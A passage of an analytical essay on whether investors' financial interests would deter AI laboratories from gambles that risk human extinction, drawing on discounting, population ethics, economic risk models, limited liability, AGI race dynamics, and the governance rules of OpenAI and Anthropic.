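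Giglio and colleagues found that homes on hundred-year leases cost 10 to 15 per cent less than freeholds. The two kinds of home rented for the same amount, so the freeholds don't seem to have been better buildings. With a constant discount rate of 6.5 per cent and rents growing by 2 per cent a year, the price gap should be at most about 1 per cent. Since real rents grow by only about half a per cent a year, the gap they found implies a discount rate below 2.6 per cent for income more than a century away.

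If investors valued companies' distant earnings as these buyers valued distant rents, extinction in a century would cost them at least a tenth of their portfolio. Investors may demand more compensation for the risk that a company will fail than for the risk that a neighbourhood will decline, but the evidence still makes the figure of under 1 per cent look too low. However, leases with more than 700 years to run sold for the same price as freeholds, so buyers paid nothing detectable for the years after that, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

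### Endowments, later owners and descendants

Even a permanent fund pays out most of its value fairly early. An endowment that earns 7 per cent and spends 4 grows by about 3 per cent a year, and only about 2 per cent of its present value comes from spending after the first hundred years. A defender of the investor argument may reply that the most important investors are unusually patient. Universities and sovereign wealth funds expect to exist for centuries, and the economist James Tobin wrote in 1974 that an endowment's trustees should protect its future beneficiaries against the claims of its present ones. Trustees could spend less now, but today's students and pensioners would object.

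Another reply is that investors have a financial interest in what happens after their deaths, because they can sell their shares. The price an investor gets in ten years will depend on what her buyer expects to get ten years after that, and so on down a chain of owners. For the same reason, a man of sixty will pay extra for a lease likely to outlast him.

Resale doesn't remove the discount, however. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, with 2 per cent growth, 62 per cent of a portfolio's value today comes from what its owner can sell it for in ten years. That share shrinks to 62 per cent of itself with each later owner, so after ten owners less than 1 per cent is left, the same as if one owner had held the portfolio for the whole century. Resale also passes a future loss back to today's owner only if buyers know about the danger. An owner who learns of it before them can sell at the old price,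 and people who work at the laboratory are best placed to learn first.

Investors also care about their children. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, calculated how much difference this makes. In their model, each person faces a constant yearly risk *m* of dying, and humanity faces a constant yearly risk *M* of extinction. A selfish person discounts the future at roughly *m* + *M*, because either event would end her life. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself also counts what they will consume. If births replace deaths, so that the family stays the same size, her discount rate falls to *M*, because someone in the family will still be there to benefit after she dies.

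An investor like this would be extraordinarily patient if *M* were small. But children do not insure against extinction, which would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, humanity can expect to last about 100 years, and permanently cutting the risk to 0.99 per cent adds about one year. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and permanently cutting it by the same amount, to 0.09 per cent, adds about 111 years. The paradox applies to small reductions in risk, but removing a large risk altogether is still worth more than removing a small one.

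Investors might give distant earnings even less weight if they came to believe in the danger of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people who expected extinction would save less, since they might not live to spend the money, and that this would raise real interest rates. Investors would then discount future earnings at a higher rate.

Real people also seem far less patient than the devoted ancestor in the model. In a review of experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite, the average discount rate was about 33 per cent a year, although estimates varied enormously. Economists usually assume about 5 per cent when they model a whole economy. Investors may also love their own descendants without caring as much about other people's. Share prices mostly reflect the next century or two, when many people will still have no investor among their ancestors, although over thousands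 of years family trees merge and an investor may become an ancestor of almost everyone.

### A discount rate of zero

Suppose investors gave earnings in a thousand years the same weight as earnings next year. The earlier formula for the share price would then stop working, because an endless stream of undiscounted earnings has infinite value. So suppose also that humanity would otherwise last a million years and that earnings don't grow. In the example, the world's companies earn 5 per cent of $100 trillion, or $5 trillion a year. Extinction would then cost investors $5 quintillion, and they would give up nearly anything to prevent it.

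That would greatly improve the investor argument's practical advice, but the sum would still consist of company earnings. Five trillion dollars a year divided among 8 billion people is $625 each, so someone who lives for eighty years would add $50,000 to the sum as a worker and a customer. (At the original 7 per cent discount rate, with 2 per cent growth, someone born a hundred years from now would add about $100.) The sum doesn't include what her life would be worth to her, and if she lived like the farmer who trades only with her neighbours, she would add nothing to it.

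If AI systems ran companies that mined, manufactured and traded with one another, those companies might keep making profits after every human had died. No investor would be left to receive the money, but the sum of future earnings would be just as large. Lowering the discount rate gives more weight to the distant future, but the calculation still leaves people out.

### People who owe their existence to the choice

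A duty owed directly to the people a firm endangers seems to avoid these problems. Death in 2126 will be as bad for the person who dies as death is for someone today, and that person's claim not to be killed doesn't shrink by 7 per cent a year. If extinction comes in fifty years, many of its victims are already alive. But if it comes in a hundred, almost none of them exist yet, and it is less clear that a laboratory can wrong them.

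The difficulty is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Large decisions change whom people meet and when they have children, so within a few generations they change who exists.

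In Parfit's main example, a community can conserve its resources or deplete them. If it depletes them, people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that, though the later lives are still worth living. Depletion looks wrong, but if the community had conserved its resources, none of those later people would have existed, so depletion hasn't made any of them worse off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, the problem arises from combining this fact with the intuition that what is bad must be bad for someone.

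The same reasoning applies to an AI laboratory. Suppose a laboratory releases a model this spring instead of spending another year making it safe. The release changes people's jobs, journeys and marriages worldwide, and so affects which children are born. A century later, a flaw in the model causes a catastrophe that kills millions of people at about the age of forty, after lives they were glad to have. If the laboratory had waited, these people would never have existed, and others would have lived instead. If wronging someone requires making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the laboratory has wronged none of the dead.

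One response to the non-identity problem is to deny that wronging someone requires making their life worse. A nurse who reads a neighbour's medical file, for example, wrongs him without making his life worse. Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, attribute the problem to theories in which every reason to act is a reason to bring about the best outcome. They argue that if people have claims on one another regardless of the outcome, the victims in these cases can have been wronged.

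Rahul Kumar offered a fuller answer in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003), based on Scanlon's test of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Kumar points out that we don't need to know who somebody is to know what we owe her. We can work out what an employer owes an employee from the interests that employees typically have, and an employee can complain if her employer ignores those interests. Similarly, we can ask what someone living in the next century would have reason to object to, whoever she turns out to be. Anyone alive then can say that the laboratory wronged her, even though a safer choice would have led to someone else being alive instead.

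In *Navigating Nonidentity*, Martin (2024) distinguishes two versions of this answer and rejects both. In the first, the type of person has the reason to object. But Scanlon's theory concerns what we owe to persons, and a type is not a person. Martin thinks that if a real employee didn't have the interests we attribute to employees in general, her actual interests should decide what we owe her. In the second version, the actual person objects because the principle is bad for people of her type. But Scanlon accepts only people's own reasons as objections, and it is hard to see why someone who is glad that the policy led to her existence should object on behalf of a type.

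These are serious problems for Kumar when the benefit and the harm come from the same choice, as they do in Parfit's example. In many catastrophes, they come from different choices. For example, a man drives across town to hide a bomb under a school, with a timer set for a hundred years. His car holds up traffic, people meet different partners as a result, and none of the children the bomb kills would have existed if he had stayed at home. They exist because of his drive, but he still murders them, because he could have made the same drive without the bomb.

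If the laboratory could have released its model on the same day with a safeguard that prevented the catastrophe, or could have repaired the flaw later, it is in the same position as the bomber. Although the victims would not have existed without the release, either step would have saved them without preventing their births. The non-identity problem is an obstacle only if every way of avoiding the danger would have changed who was born. Even then, it seems more likely that our theories of wronging are incomplete than that the dead have no complaint.

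### The people who would never live

Extinction raises a further problem that none of these answers solves. The people it kills have claims against whoever caused it, but the people who would have lived afterwards never exist. Kumar's employee can complain because she fits a description of someone the employer owes something to. After extinction, nobody fits the description "person living in the next century". Scanlon holds that the people we can wrong are, in a phrase Martin quotes, "all those who do, have, or will actually exist".

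Some philosophers reply that merely possible people can have a claim to exist. That would solve the problem, but it would also mean that every couple who decided against another child was ignoring somebody's claim, even if they had good enough reasons. This is hard to accept, because most people don't think such a couple owes anyone an explanation.

In 2017, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent a great many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and cause them psychological suffering. She argues that only the last two count within Scanlon's theory, because only they give an actual person something to object to. She accepts that humanity could therefore die out without anyone having acted wrongly, if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody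 suffered as a result.

Finneron-Burns holds that we can wrong people who will exist, but not people who never will. Her *What we owe to future people* (2024) develops a contractualist account of our duties to later generations, and Martin counts her among the supporters of Kumar's answer to the non-identity problem.

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick agrees that we don't owe it to possible people to create them. But he thinks extinction would still be bad, because humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He bases this value on capacities such as language, rational thought, morality, art and science, and concludes that we have reason to make sure humanity survives and flourishes.

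Frick's reason is impersonal, which means it is a reason to protect or promote something valuable even though we don't owe it to anyone in particular to do so. Slashing a painting may wrong its owner and the people who would have enjoyed it. Many people would say it also destroys something worth keeping, and that this would be true even if the painting had no owner and nobody would ever have seen it again.

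The best-known impersonal theory, which is simpler than Frick's, is that we should produce as much total happiness as possible, no matter who enjoys it. On that theory, extinction is terrible because it prevents an enormous number of happy lives. But the theory also implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, if the vast population had more total happiness. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Frick avoids it because valuing something doesn't always mean wanting more of it, just as someone who admires the Great Sphinx wants it to last but doesn't want to build another.

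In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns objects that human beings, unlike the Sphinx, die. If Frick is talking about the value of individual humans, his principle allows us to cherish those who exist without creating any more, and humanity will die out. She suggests a forest as a better comparison. We can value a forest without wanting more forests, but we have to let new trees grow in it. Frick can accept this as an amendment to his view. He can say that humanity, like the forest, is what matters and that we need enough new people to keep it alive, though neither he nor Finneron-Burns can say exactly how many.

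Finneron-Burns's other worry, which matters more for AI, is that if humanity is valuable because of what it can do, conscious machines that reasoned, made art and cared about justice might preserve that value after we had gone. She notes that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define humanity broadly enough to include such successors, and that Derek Shiller has argued for engineering our own extinction to make room for artificial minds with better lives. She thinks humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, because it matters to us that our own kind does these things. So an impersonal reason to prevent extinction may not be a reason to prevent machines from replacing us, depending on what we think is valuable about ourselves.

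Suppose a training run carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, but will otherwise produce medicines that lower every living person's chance of an early death by 5 percentage points. The run improves the prospects of everyone alive, so on Frick's test for risky vaccines, nobody alive may have a strong enough complaint to forbid it. The people who would never be born can't complain either. If the run is still wrong because it risks the whole human future, the laboratory needs a reason to stop that doesn't depend on any particular person's complaint.

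People who reject impersonal reasons ask for whom the loss of that future would be bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people, and on that view nobody is missing anything if the planet is empty. Jonathan Bennett wanted the human adventure to continue, but in 1978 he treated this as a personal preference that others need not share. Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard argue instead that letting humanity die out would wrong earlier generations who made sacrifices for those who came after them. Finneron-Burns doubts this, and it is strange to think that the main victims of extinction would be people who were already dead.

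Someone who follows Narveson can still oppose most reckless training runs as firmly as anyone else, for the sake of the 8 billion people they might kill. She would allow the run that promised the medicines if the odds were that good for everyone alive, much as she would allow a patient to choose a dangerous operation. People who believe in impersonal reasons reject this comparison because the patient risks only his own life, while the laboratory would also risk everything that people might do after the present generation.

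## When a catastrophic gamble is good for investors

The medicines in that example would help everyone alive. Now suppose a training run will either make investors much richer or kill everyone, and has no other possible benefit. The investor argument should rule out this run if it rules out anything. But it depends on whether investors' losses outweigh their gains, so if the gains are large enough, it implies that the firm should go ahead.

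### Double or nothing

Suppose a successful run would double the value of an investor's portfolio and a failed one would destroy everything. If her portfolio is worth *W* today and the chance of failure is *p*, she will have, on average,

(1 − *p*) × 2*W* + *p* × 0 = 2(1 − *p*)*W*.

A risk-neutral investor cares only about this average, so she values an even chance of $200 as much as a certain $100. She accepts the gamble whenever 2(1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *W*, that is, when the chance of failure is below 50 per cent. If that chance is 49 per cent, she gains 2 per cent on average, and the expected number of deaths is 3.9 billion.

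If success multiplies her portfolio by *k* instead of 2, her threshold is 1 − 1/*k*. For a tenfold gain, she would accept any chance of failure below 90 per cent.

Diversification makes the universal owner more careful, as defenders of the investor argument would expect. If success doubles only the laboratory's own shares, and these make up 5 per cent of her index fund, the fund grows by 5 per cent and her threshold is about 4.8 per cent. That is far lower than 50 per cent, but a risk just below it still means about 380 million expected deaths. A powerful AI system might also raise the profits of the companies that use it. If the whole market doubled, her threshold would be 50 per cent again.

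The threshold also falls if the gains arrive slowly. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that they might, because growth depends on a chain of tasks and speeds up only once AI can do nearly all of them. The risks may come sooner, since someone can do great damage by attacking a single link, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory. If the investor waits ten years for the extra money and discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth about half as much to her today, and her threshold drops to 34 per cent.

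### Risk aversion and the value of a year of life

Few people would stake their savings on a coin toss, even at slightly favourable odds. Economists describe this risk aversion with a utility function, which measures how much good a given amount of money does someone. Her utility rises more slowly as she gets richer. If an investor's utility is the square root of her wealth, doubling her wealth raises her utility by only 41 per cent. Her threshold for a gamble that will either double her wealth or wipe it out is therefore a 29 per cent chance of losing everything.

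If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, losing everything is infinitely bad, so she refuses the gamble even if the chance of failure is one in a billion. That can't be right either, since people accept larger risks every time they cross a road. The calculation goes wrong because it treats death as an extreme form of poverty. A better model has to include a measure of how bad death is compared with poverty.

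Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that he published in a journal the following year, does so by setting the utility of death at zero and using what Americans will pay for safety to work out the value of being alive. On these figures, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. His model concerns a planner who decides on behalf of everyone, not an investor. The planner can use an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and should keep using it as long as

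*g* > *δ* × *v*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At the start *v* is 6, so the right-hand side is 6 per cent and the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and *v* rises. When it reaches 10, the planner stops.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A γ of 1 gives the logarithmic function.

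| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

With a γ of 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. Jones made up the yearly risk of 1 per cent for illustration, and the answer is very sensitive to it. At 2 per cent a year, the right-hand side starts at 12 per cent and the planner never switches the system on, whatever γ is.

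In a second version of the model, all the extinction risk comes at once, when the planner adopts the system. If γ is 2 or more, the benefit from consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7 per cent if γ is 2, and 2.6 per cent if it is 3. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly concludes that, with realistic risk aversion, a benevolent planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

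Jones's assumptions also apply to the original gamble if the investor's consumption doubles along with her portfolio. Her threshold is then about 10 per cent with a γ of 1, 8 per cent with a γ of 2 and 6 per cent with a γ of 3. Most of the fall from 50 per cent comes from her wish to stay alive, not from risk aversion. If she were risk-neutral about money but valued a year of life at six times her consumption, doubling her consumption would raise the value of her year from 6 units to 7. She would then refuse any risk above one in seven, or 14 per cent.

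### Extinction kills investors too

A defender of the investor argument will reply that no sane investor would accept a 49 per cent chance of dying to double her money, so the gamble is against investors' interests.

Investors' interests do rule out a catastrophic gamble, but the interest that rules it out is staying alive, which has nothing to do with investing. An investor also has an interest as an owner of assets, which is at stake whenever her portfolio might lose value. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that at the $10 million regulators assign to a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than the country's annual output per person. If she has $200,000 in a retirement account, the same risk costs her an expected $2,000 as an owner. If she sold everything and spent the money, she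 would no longer face that $2,000 loss, but avoiding the risk would still be worth $100,000 to her.

People who aren't investors have this interest in survival too. Jones calculates that in most scenarios it would justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP each year on reducing the danger from AI, even if people cared nothing for future generations. The optimal share averaged more than 8 per cent across his simulations. He calls this perspective selfish, but everyone alive has the same selfish reason, so a defender who appeals to it is no longer making an argument about investors.

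In Jones's model, rich people have less reason than poor people to gamble their lives for extra consumption, because it matters less to them. This gives some support to a defender who hopes that rich investors will protect everyone else. But the poor people in the model share in the growth, whereas someone who bears the risk of the run and gets none of the money has a threshold of zero for acceptable risk.

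Wanting to stay alive can also be a reason to gamble. If AI also halved the normal death rate in Jones's model, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable one-time risk of extinction would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent with a γ of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent with a γ of 3. Longer life offsets the danger of death much more effectively than money does, because its value doesn't fall as people get richer. People might reasonably disagree about whether to take that gamble, but owning shares gives nobody a better claim to decide.

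### Limited liability

Most dangerous gambles wouldn't kill the investors, and the law limits what shareholders can lose in them. If a company owes more than it can pay, it goes bankrupt and its shares become worthless, but its creditors can't take the shareholders' houses. This rule, called limited liability, lets people invest in companies they don't run without risking everything they own, and large companies would struggle to raise money without it.

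Suppose a laboratory worth $500 billion is about to release a model. There is a 90 per cent chance that the release will add $200 billion to the laboratory's value, and a 10 per cent chance that it will cause $10 trillion of damage, for which the laboratory is liable. The shareholders can lose only their $500 billion, so on average they gain:

0.9 × $200 billion − 0.1 × $500 billion = $130 billion.

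If investors had to pay for all the damage, they would lose $820 billion on average and would want to stop the release. As it is, other people would bear at least $9.5 trillion of the damage. The victims would probably recover much less than $500 billion, because the market value of an AI company consists largely of expected profits, which would vanish with the company.

Once the damage exceeds what the company can pay, further damage costs the shareholders nothing, because their shares can't fall below zero. This is true even if another million people die. A universal owner would lose more, but only up to the value of its portfolio.

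Shareholders have even more reason to gamble when a company is already failing, which economists call gambling for resurrection. If the same laboratory couldn't meet its spending commitments and its shares had fallen to $10 billion in total, the shareholders would gain on average even if the release had a 90 per cent chance of failure. Their expected gain would be a tenth of $200 billion, or $20 billion, and their expected loss would be nine tenths of $10 billion, or $9 billion.

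Competition can push firms into gambles that are bad even for their investors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most tasks. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer firms, the expected payoff is positive, so their investors have no financial reason to object.

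A simple example shows how such a race can happen. Suppose a rival has started a run with a 60 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the investor's laboratory stays out, the expected value of her portfolio falls to 40 per cent of its current value. If her laboratory joins in, the risk rises to 65 per cent, but success doubles her money, so the expected value is 70 per cent of the current value. She does better by joining, although she would have done better still if neither laboratory had started. A universal owner with shares in both laboratories would want to stop both. But if the risk with both running were 40 per cent, and success would double its portfolio, it would want both to go ahead.

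### What investors said and did in 2026

In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". One of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The company was preparing to sell its shares, an obvious time for investors to worry.

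Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several people in finance about the risk of AI catastrophe for the news site Axios. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said that investors didn't care, and that the question of whether a company might end civilisation didn't generally come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were more interested in how much revenue the companies could earn. Peck explains that fear might even help the AI companies, because if their models are dangerous enough, other companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. The danger to everyone else would then raise the value of the firm that helped to create it.

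Others were more worried. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that investors were "all over the map", and that some feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their holdings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, thought it significant that Anthropic's own founder had given a numerical estimate of the danger. But he was far less worried about the end of humanity than about an operational or security failure, like the faulty update that erased much of the software company CrowdStrike's market value. These few interviews may not represent investors in general, but even the worried investors in them were mostly concerned about the value of their shares.

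Two months later Anthropic held the largest share sale in history. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that the company raised about $79.4 billion by selling more than 956 million shares at $83 each. Existing stockholders sold another 23 million, which brought the total to just over $81.3 billion. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but buyers wanted more than were on offer. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, according to Direct Message News.

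So investors paid more than the company had planned to ask, even though the prospectus mentioned existential risk. It doesn't follow that they knowingly accepted a serious risk of extinction for profit. Many probably think the danger is exaggerated, or that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to avoid it. Others may think, correctly, that their own purchase makes almost no difference, since $10,000 of shares is only about one part in 8 million of what Anthropic raised.

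An investor who took the danger very seriously could still have a financial reason to buy shares in an AI company. Suppose she believes that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone whatever she does, and she is choosing between Anthropic's shares and a government bond. Both are worthless if humanity dies out, so the danger lowers the expected value of each by a tenth, and she should choose whichever will do better if humanity survives. The share price is therefore a poor guide to how much extinction risk investors see. For the same reason, the threat that investors will sell might deter a company from risking a CrowdStrike-sized failure, but it gives managers little reason to avoid causing human extinction.

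### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

If a dangerous gamble can be in investors' interests, one remedy is to forbid directors from considering those interests when they make decisions about safety. OpenAI accepted such a rule in October 2025. It was founded as a nonprofit in 2015 and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to drop that plan, and agreed not to object to a revised one if it met their conditions.

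The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the corporation's directors to consider only its mission, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition and adds that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity".

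A safety committee of the nonprofit's board must approve the corporation's actions on safety and can halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can attend the corporation's board meetings but can't be a director of the corporation.

A director who follows this rule can't count a doubled portfolio, or even a tenfold gain, as a reason to take the gamble. But the rule doesn't forbid every gamble. Jones's planner also gives no weight to stockholders as such, and would accept a 5 per cent risk of extinction in return for fast growth and much longer lives. A director might sincerely believe that such a gamble serves the mission, because the mission concerns what benefits humanity as a whole. A duty to the public would also require the director to justify the gamble to each person who might die.

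Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the original plan, welcomed the rule in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) but pointed out several weaknesses. The rule covers only safety and security decisions, so directors may still consider stockholders when deciding what to lobby for. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so their duties depend on which board they are acting for. Two thirds of the stockholders can vote to remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

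The nonprofit is also a large investor. It received a 26 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. Even so, a follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026), ranked the rule as the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general had won.

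Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI removed every reference to safety from the mission statement on its latest tax form. This matters less than it might seem, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The memorandum also requires the corporation to publish OpenAI's charter, which includes long-term safety among its principles.

A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can't easily tell what directors were thinking. Bonta, who sued OpenAI a year after signing the memorandum, can win his case without showing that any director thought about the share price. Winning wouldn't prove that one did, because a company can lose control of its models through carelessness alone.

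### Balancing at a public benefit corporation

Most public benefit corporations, including Anthropic, have no rule like OpenAI's. Their directors only have a duty to balance stockholders' interests with other people's. Not For Private Gain pointed out in an earlier letter about OpenAI's plans that these directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the company writes one into its certificate of incorporation.

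Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight a board should give each interest. Suppose a release would add $30 billion to the value of a laboratory's shares and has a 1 per cent chance of killing 200,000 people. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths, or $20 billion if each death is valued at $10 million. A board that weighted the gain and the deaths equally would go ahead. If it gave the deaths three times as much weight, it would refuse unless the gain to stockholders exceeded $60 billion. Under OpenAI's rule, a larger gain to stockholders would never be a reason to go ahead.

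The duty to balance does give directors more freedom to turn money down. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations, but they would not be obliged to refuse. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly.

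Anthropic's main safeguard is the trust that helps choose its directors. The five trustees elect three of the seven directors, and the founders and other shareholders elect three more. The trust has a say in nominating the seventh, but the appointment needs the consent of a committee that Ortutay expects the founders to control. Gadinis says the trustees can't decide what directors do from day to day and may be unable to remove a majority of them. Even the directors the trustees choose have to weigh stockholders' financial interests along with other interests.

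Direct Message News reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Anyone relying on that promise, which is stricter than the duty to balance, would want to know who could enforce it. The attorneys general can intervene at OpenAI because they supervise the nonprofit that controls it. Anthropic has no such nonprofit above it, and Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue directors for failing to balance the interests properly. Anthropic's directors must consider the interests of the farmer outside the village, but if they gave her life no weight, she would have to rely on a stockholder to sue.

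## Investors who care about other people

A stockholder might well sue on the farmer's behalf, because investors care about more than money. Many of them give to charity, and most would be horrified to learn that a company they partly owned had started an epidemic. The investor argument, as described so far, leaves out these feelings because it is based only on the market value of what investors own. The main proposed repair is that a company should serve shareholder welfare, which means everything its shareholders care about, including moral concerns, and should ask them to vote on what they want.

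The theory comes from the economists Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate, and Luigi Zingales. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they start from ordinary behaviour and ask why a woman who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage wouldn't want a company she owns shares in to do the same.

### Harms that a dividend can't undo

Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and let their shareholders do good with it. Hart and Zingales agree with him about charity. If a company gives $1 million to a hospital, its shareholders could have taken the $1 million as a dividend and given it themselves. But Friedman's approach works only when the good deed can be separated from the business. Walmart has sold high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder troubled by the shootings could spend her dividends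 on a gun control campaign, but that may do much less good than Walmart could by not selling the magazines.

Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, add the example of Costco, a supermarket chain that raises chickens with antibiotics and so helps bacteria become resistant. Shareholders cannot undo that harm on their own. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case of the same problem. Once a laboratory has published a model that can help people build weapons, nobody can recall all the copies, and shareholders cannot use their dividends to bring back people killed by a pathogen. Shareholders who care about those people need the company to act beforehand.

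Investors who care about other people could try to influence a company by selling their shares, or a public-spirited buyer could take it over. Hart and Zingales think neither is likely to work. Suppose a company can earn $100 with a clean technology, or $150 with a dirty one that does $60 of damage to other people. If it is clean, its shares are worth $100 in total. A bidder who doesn't care about the damage can offer $120, switch to the dirty technology and gain $30. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision will almost certainly not settle whether the bid succeeds, so she takes the money, even if most shareholders would have voted against the bid. Nobody has a similar financial reason to clean up a dirty company, because a buyer who paid $150 for it and cleaned it up would lose $50. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift", but add that American law has made hostile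 takeovers much harder.

Selling shares for reasons of conscience has a similar weakness, since less scrupulous investors buy them. But in a vote, a shareholder can ask what she would want if her vote decided the outcome. Nobody can leave the sacrifice to others, because if the clean side wins, every shareholder pays part of the cost, however they voted.

### A vote on a safeguard

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, turn this into a model. Suppose a laboratory can adopt a safeguard that would cost its shareholders *δ* in total and spare other people harm worth *h*. A shareholder owns a fraction *a* of the laboratory. She gives other people's gains and losses a weight *λ*, which is 0 if she is entirely selfish and 1 if a stranger's dollar matters to her as much as her own. She votes for the safeguard if

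−*aδ* + *λ*[*h* − (1 − *a*)*δ*] > 0.

The first term is her own loss. The expression in square brackets is the net gain to everyone else, which is the harm avoided minus the other shareholders' losses.

If the safeguard costs $100 million and spares outsiders $300 million of harm, a woman who owns a millionth of the laboratory loses $100. Everyone else gains about $200 million. She therefore votes yes if she would give up a dollar to bring other people $2 million, which takes very little kindness. Larger owners need more:

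| Share of the laboratory | Owner's loss | Net gain to everyone else | Votes yes if *λ* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $100 million | $300 million | 0.33 |
| 20 per cent | $20 million | $220 million | 0.09 |
| 1 per cent | $1 million | $201 million | 0.005 |
| One millionth | $100 | $200 million | 0.0000005 |

As each shareholder's stake gets smaller, their own loss becomes negligible, and anyone even slightly concerned for others votes yes whenever *h* is greater than *δ*. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that a majority vote will adopt exactly those safeguards that prevent more harm than they cost if most investors are even slightly concerned, and none if most are entirely selfish.

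Broccardo and colleagues give the example of a decision that the chemical company DuPont made in 1984. DuPont chose to release a toxic chemical called PFOA into the Ohio River rather than spend $19 million on burning it, and the damage was later estimated at $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of the company, so burning the chemical would have cost them $3.8 million. Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision, but an owner of that size who cared only a little about strangers would have preferred to pollute. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents if DuPont had burned the chemical.

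The farmer outside the village does much better in this model than under the original investor argument, because harm to her counts even if no company loses money. Broccardo and colleagues deliberately leave out the effect of one firm's pollution on other firms' profits to study harm to people who own nothing. Diversification still helps, but now because a diversified investor gives up little money by being generous.

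That result depends on an assumption the earlier paper didn't make. In 2017 Hart and Zingales supposed that a shareholder feels responsible for harm only in proportion to her stake, so the owner of a millionth of the laboratory would feel responsible for $300 of the $300 million. She would compare that $300 with her $100 loss and vote yes only if *λ* was above a third, the same threshold as for someone who owned the whole company. So whether investors must care about others very little or a good deal to vote yes depends on how they think about harm they cause together.

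The model also takes *h* as given, although voters would have to estimate it. If the safeguard would save 300 farmers, *h* is $3 billion when voters value each life at $10 million, as American regulators do, but only $30 million when they value each life in proportion to the farmers' income. At the lower figure, even perfectly altruistic shareholders would reject the safeguard.

### People whom the voters don't care about

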